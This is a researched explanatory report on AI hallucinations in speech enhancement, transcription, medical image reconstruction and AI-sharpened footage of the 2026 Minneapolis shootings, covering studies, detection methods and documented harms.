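The generative system's output also matched the real speaker's voice less closely than the untreated recordings did, scoring 0.47 on a similarity measure while they scored 0.55. *PASE* (2025), a paper on reducing such errors, treats changes to the words and changes to the speaker's voice as separate kinds of hallucination. A recording could have either without the other, so checking only the words would not be enough.

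### Languages, accents and names

The competition gives the clearest evidence that these errors depend on language. The training data included English, German, French, Spanish and Chinese but no Japanese. The organisers tested the systems on 150 recordings in each of the six languages and used speech-recognition software to calculate the percentage of correct characters.

| Language | Noisy recording | Generative system | Winning predictive system |
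|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.3 | 68.0 | 79.2 |
| German | 76.8 | 74.0 | 82.0 |
| French | 67.3 | 68.6 | 75.8 |
| Spanish | 80.8 | 80.9 | 86.4 |
| Chinese | 69.3 | 20.1 | 75.3 |
| Japanese | 74.5 | 36.8 | 75.1 |

In heavy noise, the generative system sometimes turned Japanese into speech that resembled English or another European language, as one would expect from a prior trained mostly on those languages. Its Japanese output still received an automatic quality score of 3.07, compared with 1.94 for the noisy recordings. A listener who didn't know Japanese would have little reason to suspect a problem.

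A lack of data can't be the whole explanation, because the system did even worse on Chinese, which was in the training data. The organisers' account doesn't explain this. Chinese may have made up too little of the data, or the system may have lost the pitch differences that distinguish Chinese words. Language made much less difference to the predictive system, presumably because it stays closer to the recorded sound.

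In the next competition, the leading systems combined predictive and generative methods. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *ICASSP 2026 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* that these systems did better than those using either method alone, in a test that included five languages absent from the training data. Their short overview doesn't give results by language or a hallucination rate. Combining the methods doesn't guarantee accuracy, since one of the best combined systems in 2025 also made Japanese less accurate, with 67.9% of characters correct.

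OpenAI's models have had a milder form of this problem. In 2024, testers heard GPT-4o speak other languages with a non-native accent, and in 2026 OpenAI warned that GPT-Live might still have such accents or "gaps in fluency" in certain languages. An odd accent is usually a visible defect, as defined here, because a native speaker will hear it at once. The accent is more serious if it turns one word into another.

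Unusual names are probably also a weak point, since a model's training data may include a particular name only a few times or never. Some systems, including Zhou and colleagues' model, first convert the text into phonetic symbols, and a mistake at that stage would give the model the wrong sounds to read. The available tests provide little evidence of how often names go wrong, because one wrong name hardly changes an average over all words, and Zhou and colleagues' software was least reliable on rare words.

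### Whisper and the evidence of harm

The best-known study of harm from invented speech is about Whisper, which transcribes speech rather than generating it. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues compared Whisper's output with the recordings and found that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. They judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because they described violence or falsely linked people to events. Inventions were more common when the speaker left long pauses, as people with the language disorder aphasia often do.

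Whisper has a similar weakness to the speech generators because it also predicts one token after another, and it can continue with likely text when the audio contains little information. Newer versions still have this problem. De Oliveira and colleagues tested several, including Large v3 Turbo, on 676 enhanced recordings. The Whisper models dropped fewer words than the other recognisers but added more in the heaviest noise. In the worst case, Whisper got stuck repeating itself and made more than 21 errors for every word in the script.

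Transcription errors are only partly comparable to errors in generated audio. Koenecke and colleagues assessed how harmful the invented text could be, but they did not trace what happened to the people it described. Someone can also check a transcript against the recording, whereas a live conversation with a voice assistant may leave no recording, and the user may never see the text the assistant was supposed to say.

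There is even less evidence of harm from accidental errors in generated speech. The experiments on text-to-speech and speech enhancement counted wrong words but did not study anyone who relied on the output. OpenAI's reports describe faults but no injuries or financial losses. A system reading out medical instructions could cause serious harm by skipping the word "not", but none of these sources reports such a case.

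Translation could be one of the riskier uses. In the 2025 release notes, OpenAI suggested that a diner in Brazil could use ChatGPT's voice to translate a conversation with a waiter. If the diner asked whether a dish contained nuts and the voice left out part of the waiter's answer, they probably wouldn't notice, because each understands only one of the two languages.

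## Medical scans with added or missing tumours

AI tools can remove noise from medical scans, sharpen them and rebuild them from incomplete measurements. Researchers have also tried converting one type of scan into another, which could save the cost and radiation of a second examination. All of these methods can add or remove signs of disease, and a radiologist may be unable to check the processed scan against the original. In an early demonstration from 2018, researchers in Montreal made tumours appear and disappear in scans by changing a model's training data.

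### The Montreal experiment

In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained models to convert one type of brain MRI, FLAIR, into another, T1. Both show the same anatomy, but each tissue's brightness differs between them. The researchers used 1,700 slices, or single cross-sections, from a public set of synthetic scans. Half were healthy and half had tumours. They built the training sets from 1,400 slices and kept 300 for testing.

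The researchers trained three kinds of model on each of 11 mixtures of scans, making 33 models. The share of T1 images showing tumours ranged from 0% to 100% across the mixtures. If a model converted scans faithfully, the mixture it was trained on would not affect how many test slices showed a tumour after conversion.

CycleGAN can learn from unrelated collections of FLAIR and T1 images, so the researchers kept its FLAIR collection half healthy and changed the share of tumours only in the T1 collection. The other two models, a conditional model and a plain pixel-error model, needed pairs of images of the same slice, so the share of tumours changed in both collections together.

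### Why training can reward a false tumour

CycleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. A converter, f, turns a FLAIR slice a into an imitation T1 slice, f(a). A discriminator, D, receives a picture and gives a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that the picture is a real T1 slice. Training adjusts the discriminator to make this total as large as possible, where b is a real T1 slice:

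average of log D(b) + average of log(1 − D(f(a)))

It adjusts the converter to make a different total as small as possible:

average of −log D(f(a)) + average of |g(f(a)) − a|

The first part is the adversarial loss, which falls when the discriminator classifies converted slices as real. The second is the cycle-consistency loss. Another network, g, turns the converted slice back into a FLAIR slice, and the loss measures how much the result differs from the original.

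The adversarial loss never compares a converted slice with the correct T1 slice for that patient. It only pushes the whole set of converted slices to resemble the whole set of real ones, which is why researchers call it a distribution-matching loss. Suppose half of the FLAIR slices have tumours but only 10% of the T1 slices do, and suppose the discriminator considers nothing else. For each type of slice, the best possible discriminator gives this score:

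D = share among real slices / (share among real slices + share among converted slices)

If the converter is faithful, half of its output has tumours. A slice with a tumour then scores 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17, which gives an adversarial loss of 1.8, and a healthy slice scores 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64, which gives a loss of 0.44. The converter can therefore reduce its loss by erasing tumours, until only 10% of its output has them. By the same calculation, if 90% of the T1 slices had tumours, the converter could reduce its loss by adding them.

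The cycle-consistency loss may not prevent this, even though a slice without its tumour seems to lack the information needed to rebuild the original. Cohen and colleagues point out that the converter can encode that information elsewhere in the picture. The second network can then restore a tumour that a doctor looking at the converted slice would not see.

These errors can occur without mode interpolation, the blending that may produce extra fingers. A converter's scans could match the target images perfectly as a set, yet still show a tumour in a patient who doesn't have one.

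The conditional model also has a discriminator, but it receives the original FLAIR slice together with the real or converted T1 slice, so it should be able to detect an erased tumour by comparing the two. The researchers argue that the training mixture can still cause bias, because the discriminator may use more of its capacity for features common in the data. The pixel-error model has no discriminator, and its loss is the average of |f(a) − b|, the absolute difference between each converted slice and the correct one.

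### Results and limits of the experiment

The researchers used a small neural network instead of a doctor to label each converted slice as having a tumour or not. When a larger share of CycleGAN's T1 training images had tumours, the network labelled a larger share of the slices CycleGAN converted as having them. The labels varied less for the conditional model, but its pixel error still changed with the mix of training images.

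The pixel-error model had the least bias. It failed clearly only when it had trained on slices without tumours and then converted slices that contained them. It could convert healthy slices even when every training slice had a tumour, probably because the training slices also contained plenty of healthy tissue.

The network that replaced the doctor was right only 80% of the time. A steady error rate wouldn't explain why the results changed with the training mixture, but the network may have made different mistakes on converted slices than on real ones. It could also miss changes in tumour size, and in some examples it gave the correct label for all 33 models although the tumour visibly grew as the share of tumours in the training data increased.

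The comparison between the three methods is not entirely fair. Only CycleGAN was trained on two collections with different shares of tumours, so this mismatch, as well as the loss, could explain its poor result. In practice, though, people choose CycleGAN because they don't have matching pairs, and they may not know whether their two collections contain the same diseases.

Cohen and colleagues call their most extreme example a caricature, and the scans were synthetic. Their experiment is strong evidence that training data can cause these errors, but we can't use it to estimate how often a hospital's software makes them. The researchers advised against giving converted images to doctors for diagnosis without a way to verify them, but did not object to using such images as extra training data for other models.

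### Detail that the scanner did not record

Hospitals have more reason to use AI for reconstruction, which turns a scanner's raw measurements into a picture. An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, the coarse and fine patterns that add up to an image. Measuring all of them takes time, so a fast scan skips many and software estimates those. CT scanners can similarly use less radiation or take fewer views.

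Suppose a scanner measures only the total brightness of two neighbouring pixels, and the total is 10. The true values might be 2 and 8 because one pixel contains a small lesion. A model trained mostly on healthy tissue might output 5 and 5. Both answers fit the measurement exactly, so measuring the same total again wouldn't show which is correct.

Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, describe the general case. If A is the measurement process and A⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, the nearest thing to a way of undoing it, any reconstructed image x can be split into two parts:

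x = A⁺Ax + (I − A⁺A)x

The measurements determine the first part. The second lies in the null space, which contains every pattern the scanner can't detect. Applying A to the second part gives zero. In the example with two pixels, the reconstruction of 5 and 5 differs from the truth by +3 and −3, which add to zero. Developers often check a reconstruction by calculating what the scanner would have measured from it and comparing that with the real measurements. This check can't catch an error in the null space, and a faster scan has a larger null space.

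Granstedt and colleagues therefore call the loss of information a fundamental limit, although processing can make recorded details easier to see, for example by reducing noise. A model's prior may still fill in missing details correctly, since most people's anatomy is similar. The prior is least reliable for rare abnormalities, which are often what the doctor is looking for.

### An extra loop of bowel

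In one example, the same FDA scientists reduced an abdominal CT scan by a factor of four, then used an AI model to enlarge it. The original showed one continuous loop of bowel, but the enlarged version showed two, along with a feature resembling plaque. The errors became clear only when the enlarged version was compared with the original.

Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, developed a way to find such places automatically. They also work at the FDA, though the paper doesn't represent the agency's policy. The method, scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC), compares small patches of an AI image with the same patches of a trusted reference. It separates each patch into spatial frequencies and calculates how closely the two versions agree at each one:

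agreement = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² × Σ|F₂|²)

F₁ and F₂ are the frequency components of the two patches, the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and each sum covers one ring of similar frequencies. Agreement is normally high for coarse shapes and falls for fine detail, where noise dominates. If agreement falls below a chosen level at too coarse a scale, the program draws a red box around the patch.

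The researchers consulted a medical officer and marked errors in five CT images to decide when a drop in agreement came too early. They chose patches of 64 by 64 pixels and flagged any in which agreement fell below 0.5 at a frequency lower than about a third of the highest the pixels could represent. They then ran the program on 188 images, or 12,032 patches. For MRI, they set the thresholds using a theoretical map of null-space errors in one image and tested four others.

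The table also gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard quality score based on the average squared error of the pixels. It is measured in decibels, and higher is better.

| Image | Patches flagged | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| CT, ordinary enlargement | 39.0% | 32.9 |
| CT, AI enlargement (SRGAN) | 6.5% | 33.7 |
| CT, newer AI enlargement (SR-WGAN) | 7.5% | 36.1 |
| MRI, full data, ordinary reconstruction | 1.0% | 30.5 |
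| MRI, a third of the data, ordinary reconstruction | 30.6% | 27.7 |
| MRI, a third of the data, AI (U-Net) | 21.9% | 28.2 |
| MRI, a third of the data, older mathematical method | 21.4% | 28.1 |

The CT images in the table were sharper than the ones the AI models had trained on. With smoother images like those in training, the program flagged only 3.7% of SRGAN's patches, which suggests that unfamiliar scan settings make errors more common. In one error, SRGAN turned fat into air. Radiologists look for even small amounts of air where there should be none, so this could mislead them.

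Kc and colleagues call these figures hallucination rates, but they use the term loosely, and they acknowledge that conventional artifacts can also trigger the program. Ordinary enlargement has no learned anatomy to add, yet it had by far the highest rate in the CT test, presumably because it lost so much detail. The AI images were closer to the reference than the ordinary ones made from the same data, but the errors in the AI images may still be more dangerous because they are more plausible.

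The program missed some errors, although it often caught them in neighbouring slices, and it wrongly flagged some patches. The five CT images used to set the thresholds came from the same patient as the test images, so the program may do worse on other patients. The method's biggest limitation is that it needs a reference scan, so a developer can use it before releasing a product, but a hospital that has taken only the fast scan can't.

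### What standard quality scores miss

SR-WGAN's PSNR was more than two decibels better than SRGAN's, yet the program flagged slightly more of its patches. Some of the extra flags may have been false alarms, but the scores have a more basic problem with small errors. Mai and colleagues give a formula for how much erasing a lesion changes the PSNR:

change in PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1))

Here f is the lesion's share of the total volume, and r is the average squared error inside the lesion divided by the average elsewhere. A small stroke might leave 100 cubic millimetres of dead tissue, the volume of a sphere nearly 6 millimetres across. In a 1.4-litre brain, f is then about 0.00007. Even if r is 100, erasing the lesion changes the PSNR by only about 0.03 decibels. The misspelt street sign hardly affects an image's average error for the same reason.

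In *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026), researchers inserted a single small signal into an MRI scan and reconstructed the scan from about a sixteenth of the usual data. The AI reconstruction made the signal look like two, but it scored better than a conventional reconstruction on PSNR and structural similarity, two common measures of image quality.

*Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) reproduces an example from earlier research in which an AI reconstruction of a knee scan removed the evidence of a torn meniscus, a pad of cartilage. Buğday and colleagues also made tiny changes to the raw data of knee and brain scans, designed to make two AI models draw a false white line. The changes were practically invisible in a basic reconstruction, but they often distorted the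 AI images well beyond the line.

The researchers then tried to detect the altered scans by comparing each AI image with a conventional reconstruction. Three standard scores gave almost the same range of values for altered and unaltered scans, so the scores were not a reliable way to detect the changes. Buğday and colleagues suggest that random noise could cause similar errors, but they tested only changes that a program had designed to cause them. Random noise would rarely have such a harmful pattern, so the experiment is better evidence about the scores than about how often the models fail in normal use.

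Few studies ask doctors to examine the images, though doing so could catch more of these errors. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 brain MRI studies and found that 57 used human readers and only 18 recorded both a reader's assessment and a standard score on the same data. None reported how well the scores and the readers' diagnostic ratings agreed. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because the reviewers classified the studies mainly from titles and abstracts. Readers are not a perfect standard either. When six radiologists ranked the entries in a 2020 reconstruction competition, their agreement on scans at four times normal speed was only 0.457, where 1 means identical rankings.

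### The DREAM report on nuclear medicine

Nuclear medicine scans show where a radioactive tracer collects in the body, which helps doctors find tumours or areas with poor blood flow. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2026), a position statement known as the DREAM report, gives examples of errors in these scans. Noise removal created false lesions in PET scans and false findings about blood flow in heart scans. In another example, a PET scan that a model generated from an MRI showed too much sugar uptake in part of the brain, which the researchers warn could lead to a wrong diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease.

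That last task is especially doubtful because an MRI mainly shows structure, while a PET scan shows activity, which can change before the structure visibly does. Xia and colleagues suggest using such conversions for supporting tasks instead, such as correcting the signal in a real PET scan or adding to a training set.

The report defines hallucinations as realistic abnormalities or artifacts that the AI fabricates. It calls the removal of a real lesion an illusion, and a large, implausible error, such as an extra organ, a delusion. Kc and colleagues count both added and removed structures as hallucinations. Under the definition used here, healthy-looking tissue in place of a tumour is a hallucination, because the model has generated tissue that isn't there. Under the report's narrower definition, a company could claim a low hallucination rate even if its software often erased real lesions.

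Xia and colleagues attribute many of these errors to differences between the training data and the patient. A model trained on many liver lesions may add one to a healthy liver, and a model trained mostly on healthy people may handle a rare disease badly. This agrees with the Montreal experiment. Xia and colleagues add that several models can fit the training data equally well but give different results for a new patient, and nothing in the data shows which one is right.

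The report's evidence is mainly selected images, so it shows what kinds of error occur but not how often. According to the report, nobody has yet built a public collection of nuclear medicine images with expert labels for hallucinations, which researchers would need to train and compare detection programs.

### Radiologists and synthetic chest X-rays

One possible defence is that experienced radiologists would notice anything artificial in a picture. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with entirely generated X-rays in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*. They started with 320 real X-rays, 80 for each of four conditions: an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lung and pneumonia. They turned the findings in the original reports into prompts for two general-purpose image generators, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's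 Gemini 3 Pro Image.

Each generator made one version from the text alone and another from the text plus a normal X-ray of someone of the same sex and similar age. This produced 1,280 synthetic images. Four radiologists with 4 to 20 years of experience judged the real and synthetic images one at a time, without knowing how many were synthetic.

The radiologists recognised only 45.0% of the synthetic images but correctly accepted 92.4% of the real ones. Some of the synthetic images were based on normal X-rays. Each radiologist later saw the ones they had missed from this group again, each beside a real X-ray with the same condition, and had to choose the synthetic one. The table shows the share they identified.

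| Generator | Text alone | Text and a normal X-ray | Missed images, beside a real X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 48.7% | 30.2% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 63.5% | 37.8% | 84.4% |

Guessing would have been right half the time in the last test, so the improvement is smaller than it appears. The results also varied between readers. For GPT-Image-2, one radiologist identified 98.4% of the missed images in this test and another only 61.3%.

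The radiologists were judging where the images came from, not making a diagnosis. The study didn't check whether the generated diseases were medically accurate, and 80% of the images were synthetic, far more than would be expected in a hospital. The researchers had also asked for these diseases, so the images weren't accidental errors. Still, if radiologists miss more than half of entirely artificial X-rays, they probably can't rely on appearance to find one false detail in an otherwise real scan.

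### The case for faster and lower-dose scans

These tools have benefits. Lower doses expose patients to less radiation, and shorter scans let a hospital see more patients and give each patient less time to move and blur the picture. The time saved can also be used for other measurements. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective study assessing the validity of accelerated 2D Fast Spin Echo*, note that an extra type of knee scan makes early cartilage damage easier to detect, but takes a long time without acceleration.

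Direct comparisons of diagnoses are mostly encouraging. In one study that Mai and colleagues reviewed, two neuroradiologists compared a two-minute brain examination that used machine learning with the usual ten-minute version. They reached the same main diagnosis in 65 of 66 cases. In the remaining case, a tiny spot that might have been a recent stroke was harder to see in the fast scan, but that scan also used thicker slices, so the AI may not have been responsible. *Feasibility of an accelerated 2D-multi-contrast knee MRI protocol using deep-learning image reconstruction* (2022) found no clinically relevant difference in how well readers detected damage to the menisci and ligaments.

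A better AI model can reduce false findings. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, three readers looked for tumours that had spread to the brain. They marked 244 false tumours in total with a newer AI reconstruction and 332 with an existing one. Their overall accuracy score rose from 0.797 to 0.842 with the newer version, but the share of real tumours they found did not change significantly. Both versions used AI, so the study doesn't show whether AI is better than a conventional method.

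The benefits of AI reconstruction depend on how much data the scanner collects. According to *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it can preserve or improve the detection of faint lesions when the dose is moderately lower. With larger reductions, small faint lesions may become harder to see even though noise measurements look good. A result at half the usual dose therefore may not hold at a tenth.

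### How developers and regulators try to control the risk

The most direct safeguard is to test whether people can still use the scan for its intended task. In a task-based test, readers or a mathematical substitute for a reader look for known lesions in the processed images. The low-dose CT review recommends such tests alongside measurements of noise and sharpness. Kc and colleagues point out that each test covers only the lesions its designers chose, so it may miss AI errors that nobody thought to test for. Their own program depends less on particular lesions, so the two methods could be useful together.

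Developers can also limit what the model changes. One design lets the model alter only the part of the image that the measurements don't determine. This protects the recorded information, but the model can still invent the rest. Adding noise during training can make a model less sensitive to small changes in its input, though Granstedt and colleagues say this reduces its performance.

*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) reviews evidence from five areas of medical imaging and favours building knowledge of the scanner's physics into the model. Its best numerical evidence is an MRI system whose PSNR improved by about one decibel when it used both a physics-based check and a measure of visual similarity. That is weak support for a claim about safety, because a model could gain a decibel and still erase a small stroke from the scan.

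Much of the review concerns a different kind of system, which answers questions about scans in text. On one test, general-purpose models gave answers free of hallucinations 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for models specialised in medicine. This result shows that medical fine-tuning doesn't guarantee accuracy, but it is weak evidence about which models produce faithful images. The review also combines classifications of errors by cause, by type in nuclear medicine, and by severity on a five-level scale.

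For nuclear medicine, Xia and colleagues recommend more varied training data and clear limits on which patients and scanners a product is suitable for. They also suggest averaging the output of several models, which takes more computing time, and setting a minimum dose below which hospitals should not rely on AI to remove noise. They recommend that doctors reviewing images mark and describe each suspected error, since a single quality rating leaves out too much detail.

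In the United States, the FDA has cleared several AI products for improving scans, including SubtlePET and GE HealthCare's Precision DL. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency asks companies to manage the risks of AI devices throughout development and use. Separate guidance, completed in December 2024, covers plans for changing an AI product after its release. Alshahrani and Behzad interpret these documents as creating a continuing obligation to control hallucinations. Xia and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the 2025 draft doesn't mention hallucinations by name and that hospitals don't have to monitor AI performance continuously. The American College of Radiology has started a voluntary monitoring programme, Assess-AI, partly in the hope of influencing future laws.

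### Evidence of harm to patients

False findings have appeared in real clinical images as well as in experiments. Granstedt and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Bosbach and colleagues in which AI reconstruction added false cartilage damage to a joint scan. None of the studies and reviews discussed here identifies a patient who received the wrong treatment or was injured because a reconstruction added or erased something, though they show that such harm is possible. Mai and colleagues state that their review can't estimate how often reconstruction software in hospitals erases a lesion.

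The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that the tools are safe. If AI erased a tumour from a fast scan, the hospital would usually have no full scan to compare it with. Doctors who found the tumour months later might conclude that it had been too small to see or had grown since. An added lesion is more likely to be noticed as an error, because a doctor would probably order another test, but the patient could still have needless worry or a biopsy. To measure the harm, researchers would need to give many patients both a fast and a full scan, or follow them long enough to learn which findings were real.

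## Blurred footage sharpened by AI: Minneapolis and a Washington murder trial

Bystanders often film a public event from several sides, while a hospital that takes only a fast scan has nothing to compare it with. In January 2026, people used AI to sharpen or "unmask" frames from videos of two killings in Minneapolis. Reporters could show what the software had invented because they had the original footage and other views of the same scenes. Even so, strangers attacked at least two uninvolved men online, and a senator displayed one of the enhanced pictures in the US Senate. Almost two years earlier, a judge in Washington state had kept a similarly enhanced phone video out of a murder trial.

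### Sixteen pixels from one

Enlarging a picture fourfold in each direction requires 4 × 4 = 16 pixels for every pixel in the original. Suppose brightness runs from 0 for black to 255 for white, and one pixel in a small, blurred picture has the value 100. Either of these sharp patches could have produced it:

| Patch with an upright edge | Patch with a level edge |
|---|---|
| 40 40 160 160 | 40 40 40 40 |
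| 40 40 160 160 | 40 40 40 40 |
| 40 40 160 160 | 160 160 160 160 |
| 40 40 160 160 | 160 160 160 160 |

Each patch has eight pixels at 40 and eight at 160, so each averages (8 × 40 + 8 × 160) / 16 = 100. A camera too coarse to separate the pixels would record 100 for either patch, and for a plain grey patch of sixteen 100s. There are 256¹⁶ possible patches but only 256 possible values for the single pixel, so on average more than 10³⁶ patches share each value. Measuring the pixel more carefully wouldn't reveal which way the edge ran, just as checking the data from a fast MRI scan can't reveal an error in the null space.

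The surrounding pixels help a little. If those on the left are dark and those on the right are bright, the upright edge is the better guess, but only because edges in real scenes usually continue from one place to the next. That is already an expectation about the world. A model's prior contains much more detailed expectations, such as what eyes, hands and guns usually look like. Where the pixel leaves the choice open, the software can choose only by using its prior. Indicator's *Misleading video turns Italy PM into unlikely anti-American icon* quotes a BBC Verify report on the Minneapolis pictures, which points out that these tools have no "privileged knowledge" of reality.

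Simple brightening, by contrast, multiplies every pixel's value by one number and adds another, and anyone who knows the two numbers can undo the change unless some pixels have reached pure black or white. Cropping only discards pixels. Conventional enlargement adds pixels, but it uses a fixed formula. The nearest-neighbour method would copy the value 100 into all 16 positions, which looks blocky, while the bilinear and bicubic methods calculate weighted averages of nearby pixels. Resch stresses in *When AI Invents the Pixels*, an article for defence lawyers, that no outside pictures affect these results and that another analyst can repeat the calculation.

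Conventional processing can still mislead. The *Image Processing Guidelines* from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which sets standards for forensic video work in the United States, include a contrast adjustment that brings out shadows and highlights at the expense of the tones in between. An analyst who used it could hide something grey, but the adjustment wouldn't add a wedding ring that wasn't in the footage.

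Resch describes a proof from the 2024 NeurIPS conference on machine learning that a restoration model's uncertainty about the true scene has to grow as its output becomes more realistic. For perfect realism, the uncertainty is at least twice the amount inherent in the task. A similar trade-off appears in squared error. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A program that outputs 5 always has a squared error of 25. If the picture has to look realistic, the program can't output 5, because 5 never occurs in real pictures. If it outputs 0 or 10, its squared error is 0 half the time and 100 the other half, for an average of 50. Outputting 5 is safer but leaves the picture blurry, and people use enhancement to remove blur.

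### Renee Good and the name Steve Grove

On 7 January 2026, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old American, in Minneapolis. Agents had approached her vehicle, and she had started to drive away. The agent who fired wore a mask in every eyewitness video, so users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to remove the mask.

Grok complied. In *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2026) traced the resulting pictures to frames from one bystander's video. In one version, the man points with one hand and holds a phone in the other. In others, he is smiling or has both hands on the phone. One Facebook post asked readers to help identify him and to call the Minneapolis police immediately.

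AI has to invent more to remove a mask than to sharpen a blur, because a blurred pixel records an average of what was there, while the pixels on a mask record only cloth. The smile, for example, must have been invented, because the camera could not have recorded a mouth behind the mask. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, who specialises in analysing digital images, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to hallucinate facial details (*AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*, 2026). The result can look clear, he wrote, yet be "devoid of reality with respect to biometric identification".

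By late Wednesday, people were sharing the invented face with the name Steve Grove. NPR could not immediately establish where the name came from. By the next morning, angry users had turned on at least two men with that name, neither of whom had anything to do with the shooting.

Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, woke to find his Facebook page under attack. He told reporters that he had never been to Minnesota, did not work for ICE, never went by "Steve" and had 20 inches of hair. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal. The other Steve Grove is the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, which said it was monitoring what it believed to be a "coordinated online disinformation campaign".

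The *Star Tribune*, NPR and other news organisations identified the agent as Jonathan Ross without needing to see his face. Vice President JD Vance and Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, had said that a car had dragged the agent in an earlier incident in June. Vance's details matched a federal court filing that named Ross. When Tuquero wrote the next day, federal officials had not confirmed the name.

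It is hard to determine how much the picture contributed to the harm. The publisher could have drawn the same anger by his name alone. Tuquero writes that the gun-shop owner resembled the man in the AI images, so in his case the face probably made a false rumour more convincing. A model that fills in missing detail with typical features also tends to produce a face that resembles many people, and one of them may well have the name in the rumour. The harm to Grove is still better documented than most harms in the earlier cases, since he lost an account and strangers abused him over something he had not done.

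### Alex Pretti and the headless agent

On 24 January, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive-care nurse. The Department of Homeland Security said he had approached officers with a 9 mm handgun, and Noem reportedly said he had been "brandishing" it. Local authorities said agents shot him after taking away a gun he legally owned. *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* (Briceño, 2026) reports that videos from several angles show him holding a phone before agents tackled him. According to *The New York Times* and other news outlets, authenticated footage shows an agent removing the gun from Pretti's belt holster.

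Somebody enhanced a frame from one bystander's dark, blurred video of the struggle. Thompson (2026), in *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, found the matching frame 1 minute and 3 seconds into an apparently untouched copy of the video and overlaid the two pictures to see what had changed. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) made a similar comparison. The table combines their findings with Briceño's.

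| Part of the scene | Real footage | Enhanced still |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling agent | Blurred head and hands | No head and no hands |
| Another agent's hand | Blurred | Sharp, with a wedding ring, where the kneeling agent's head should be |
| Lower left corner | Sole of a boot | Jagged lump like rock or ice |
| Pretti's right hand | A phone | Something resembling a handgun |
| Road surface | Dirt and snow | Bare, grainy asphalt |

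The general shapes match the video, and Farid also concluded that the picture was an enhanced version of a real frame. When Briceño uploaded it to Google's Gemini, the program detected an invisible watermark that Google adds to pictures its AI tools create or edit.

The enhanced still with a headless agent and the fake photograph of Pretti with a gun are almost certainly the same picture, though some reports seem to describe two. Thompson and Briceño both found it in a post by the same retired general, and both describe a kneeling officer without a head. AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026) also reports that some people mistook the object in Pretti's hand in the enhanced still for a weapon. According to Thompson, another agent had already taken Pretti's gun by the moment shown.

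The picture has a visible defect, the missing head, and two hallucinations, the gun-like object and the wedding ring. The missing head should have made people doubt the rest of the picture, but many shared it anyway. It is easier to miss than it sounds, because the scene is crowded with dark clothing and an agent's hand is where the head should be.

Dick Durbin, a Democratic senator from Illinois, displayed the still during a speech on the Senate floor on Wednesday 28 January, a day after PolitiFact published Briceño's article. The Blaze's *'Photo tells the story': Democrat senator uses fake image of Pretti shooting* (2026) dates the speech to that Wednesday. AFP's report mentions Thursday, but that was when Durbin posted a video of the speech on X. The Senate Judiciary Committee's account, *Durbin Responds To The Killing Of Alex Pretti On The Senate Floor*, is undated, but Durbin's reference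 to 3 March as five weeks away fits Wednesday.

Durbin told the Senate that the picture was "necessary to appreciate the horror of that moment", according to the transcript in Grabien's *Dem Sen. Durbin Used a Fake, AI Generated Image*. In the same speech, he accused the administration of telling Americans not to believe their eyes. His office acknowledged the mistake on Friday. A spokesperson said the photo had circulated widely online and staff had not realised until afterwards that it "had been slightly edited". This understated the change, because software had supplied most of the sharp detail in the picture.

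The picture was used again after the correction. The Federalist's *Top Dem Uses Fabricated AI Photo Of ICE* (2026) reports that an apparent staff member held it up at a House Homeland Security Committee hearing on 10 February while Representative Bennie Thompson, a Democrat, criticised Noem's account of the death. The Federalist and The Blaze are conservative outlets with an interest in embarrassing Democrats, but Durbin's office had confirmed its error, and the headless agent makes the picture easy to recognise.

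The broadcaster MS NOW, formerly MSNBC, made a separate mistake with a portrait of Pretti. The OECD's *MS NOW Admits to Airing AI-Enhanced Image of Alex Pretti*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the network showed an altered version that made him look more attractive and later issued a correction. The entry, whose summary is AI-generated, indicates that MS NOW had not known about the alteration. The altered portrait could affect how much sympathy viewers felt, though it changed nothing about the shooting. Walter Scheirer of the University of Notre Dame told AFP that even subtle changes to a person's appearance can make an image more or less favourable.

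NewsGuard, a company that tracks false information, found that tools used to enhance pictures from breaking news can "invent faces, weapons, and other critical details" that were never visible in the footage or in real life, according to its report as quoted by AFP. It also found that these fabrications can serve an agenda. The Minneapolis pictures closely fit the first finding. Durbin's use of the still shows that a fabrication can serve an agenda even when nobody intends to deceive, since his staff evidently took the picture for a photograph and it suited what he wanted to say.

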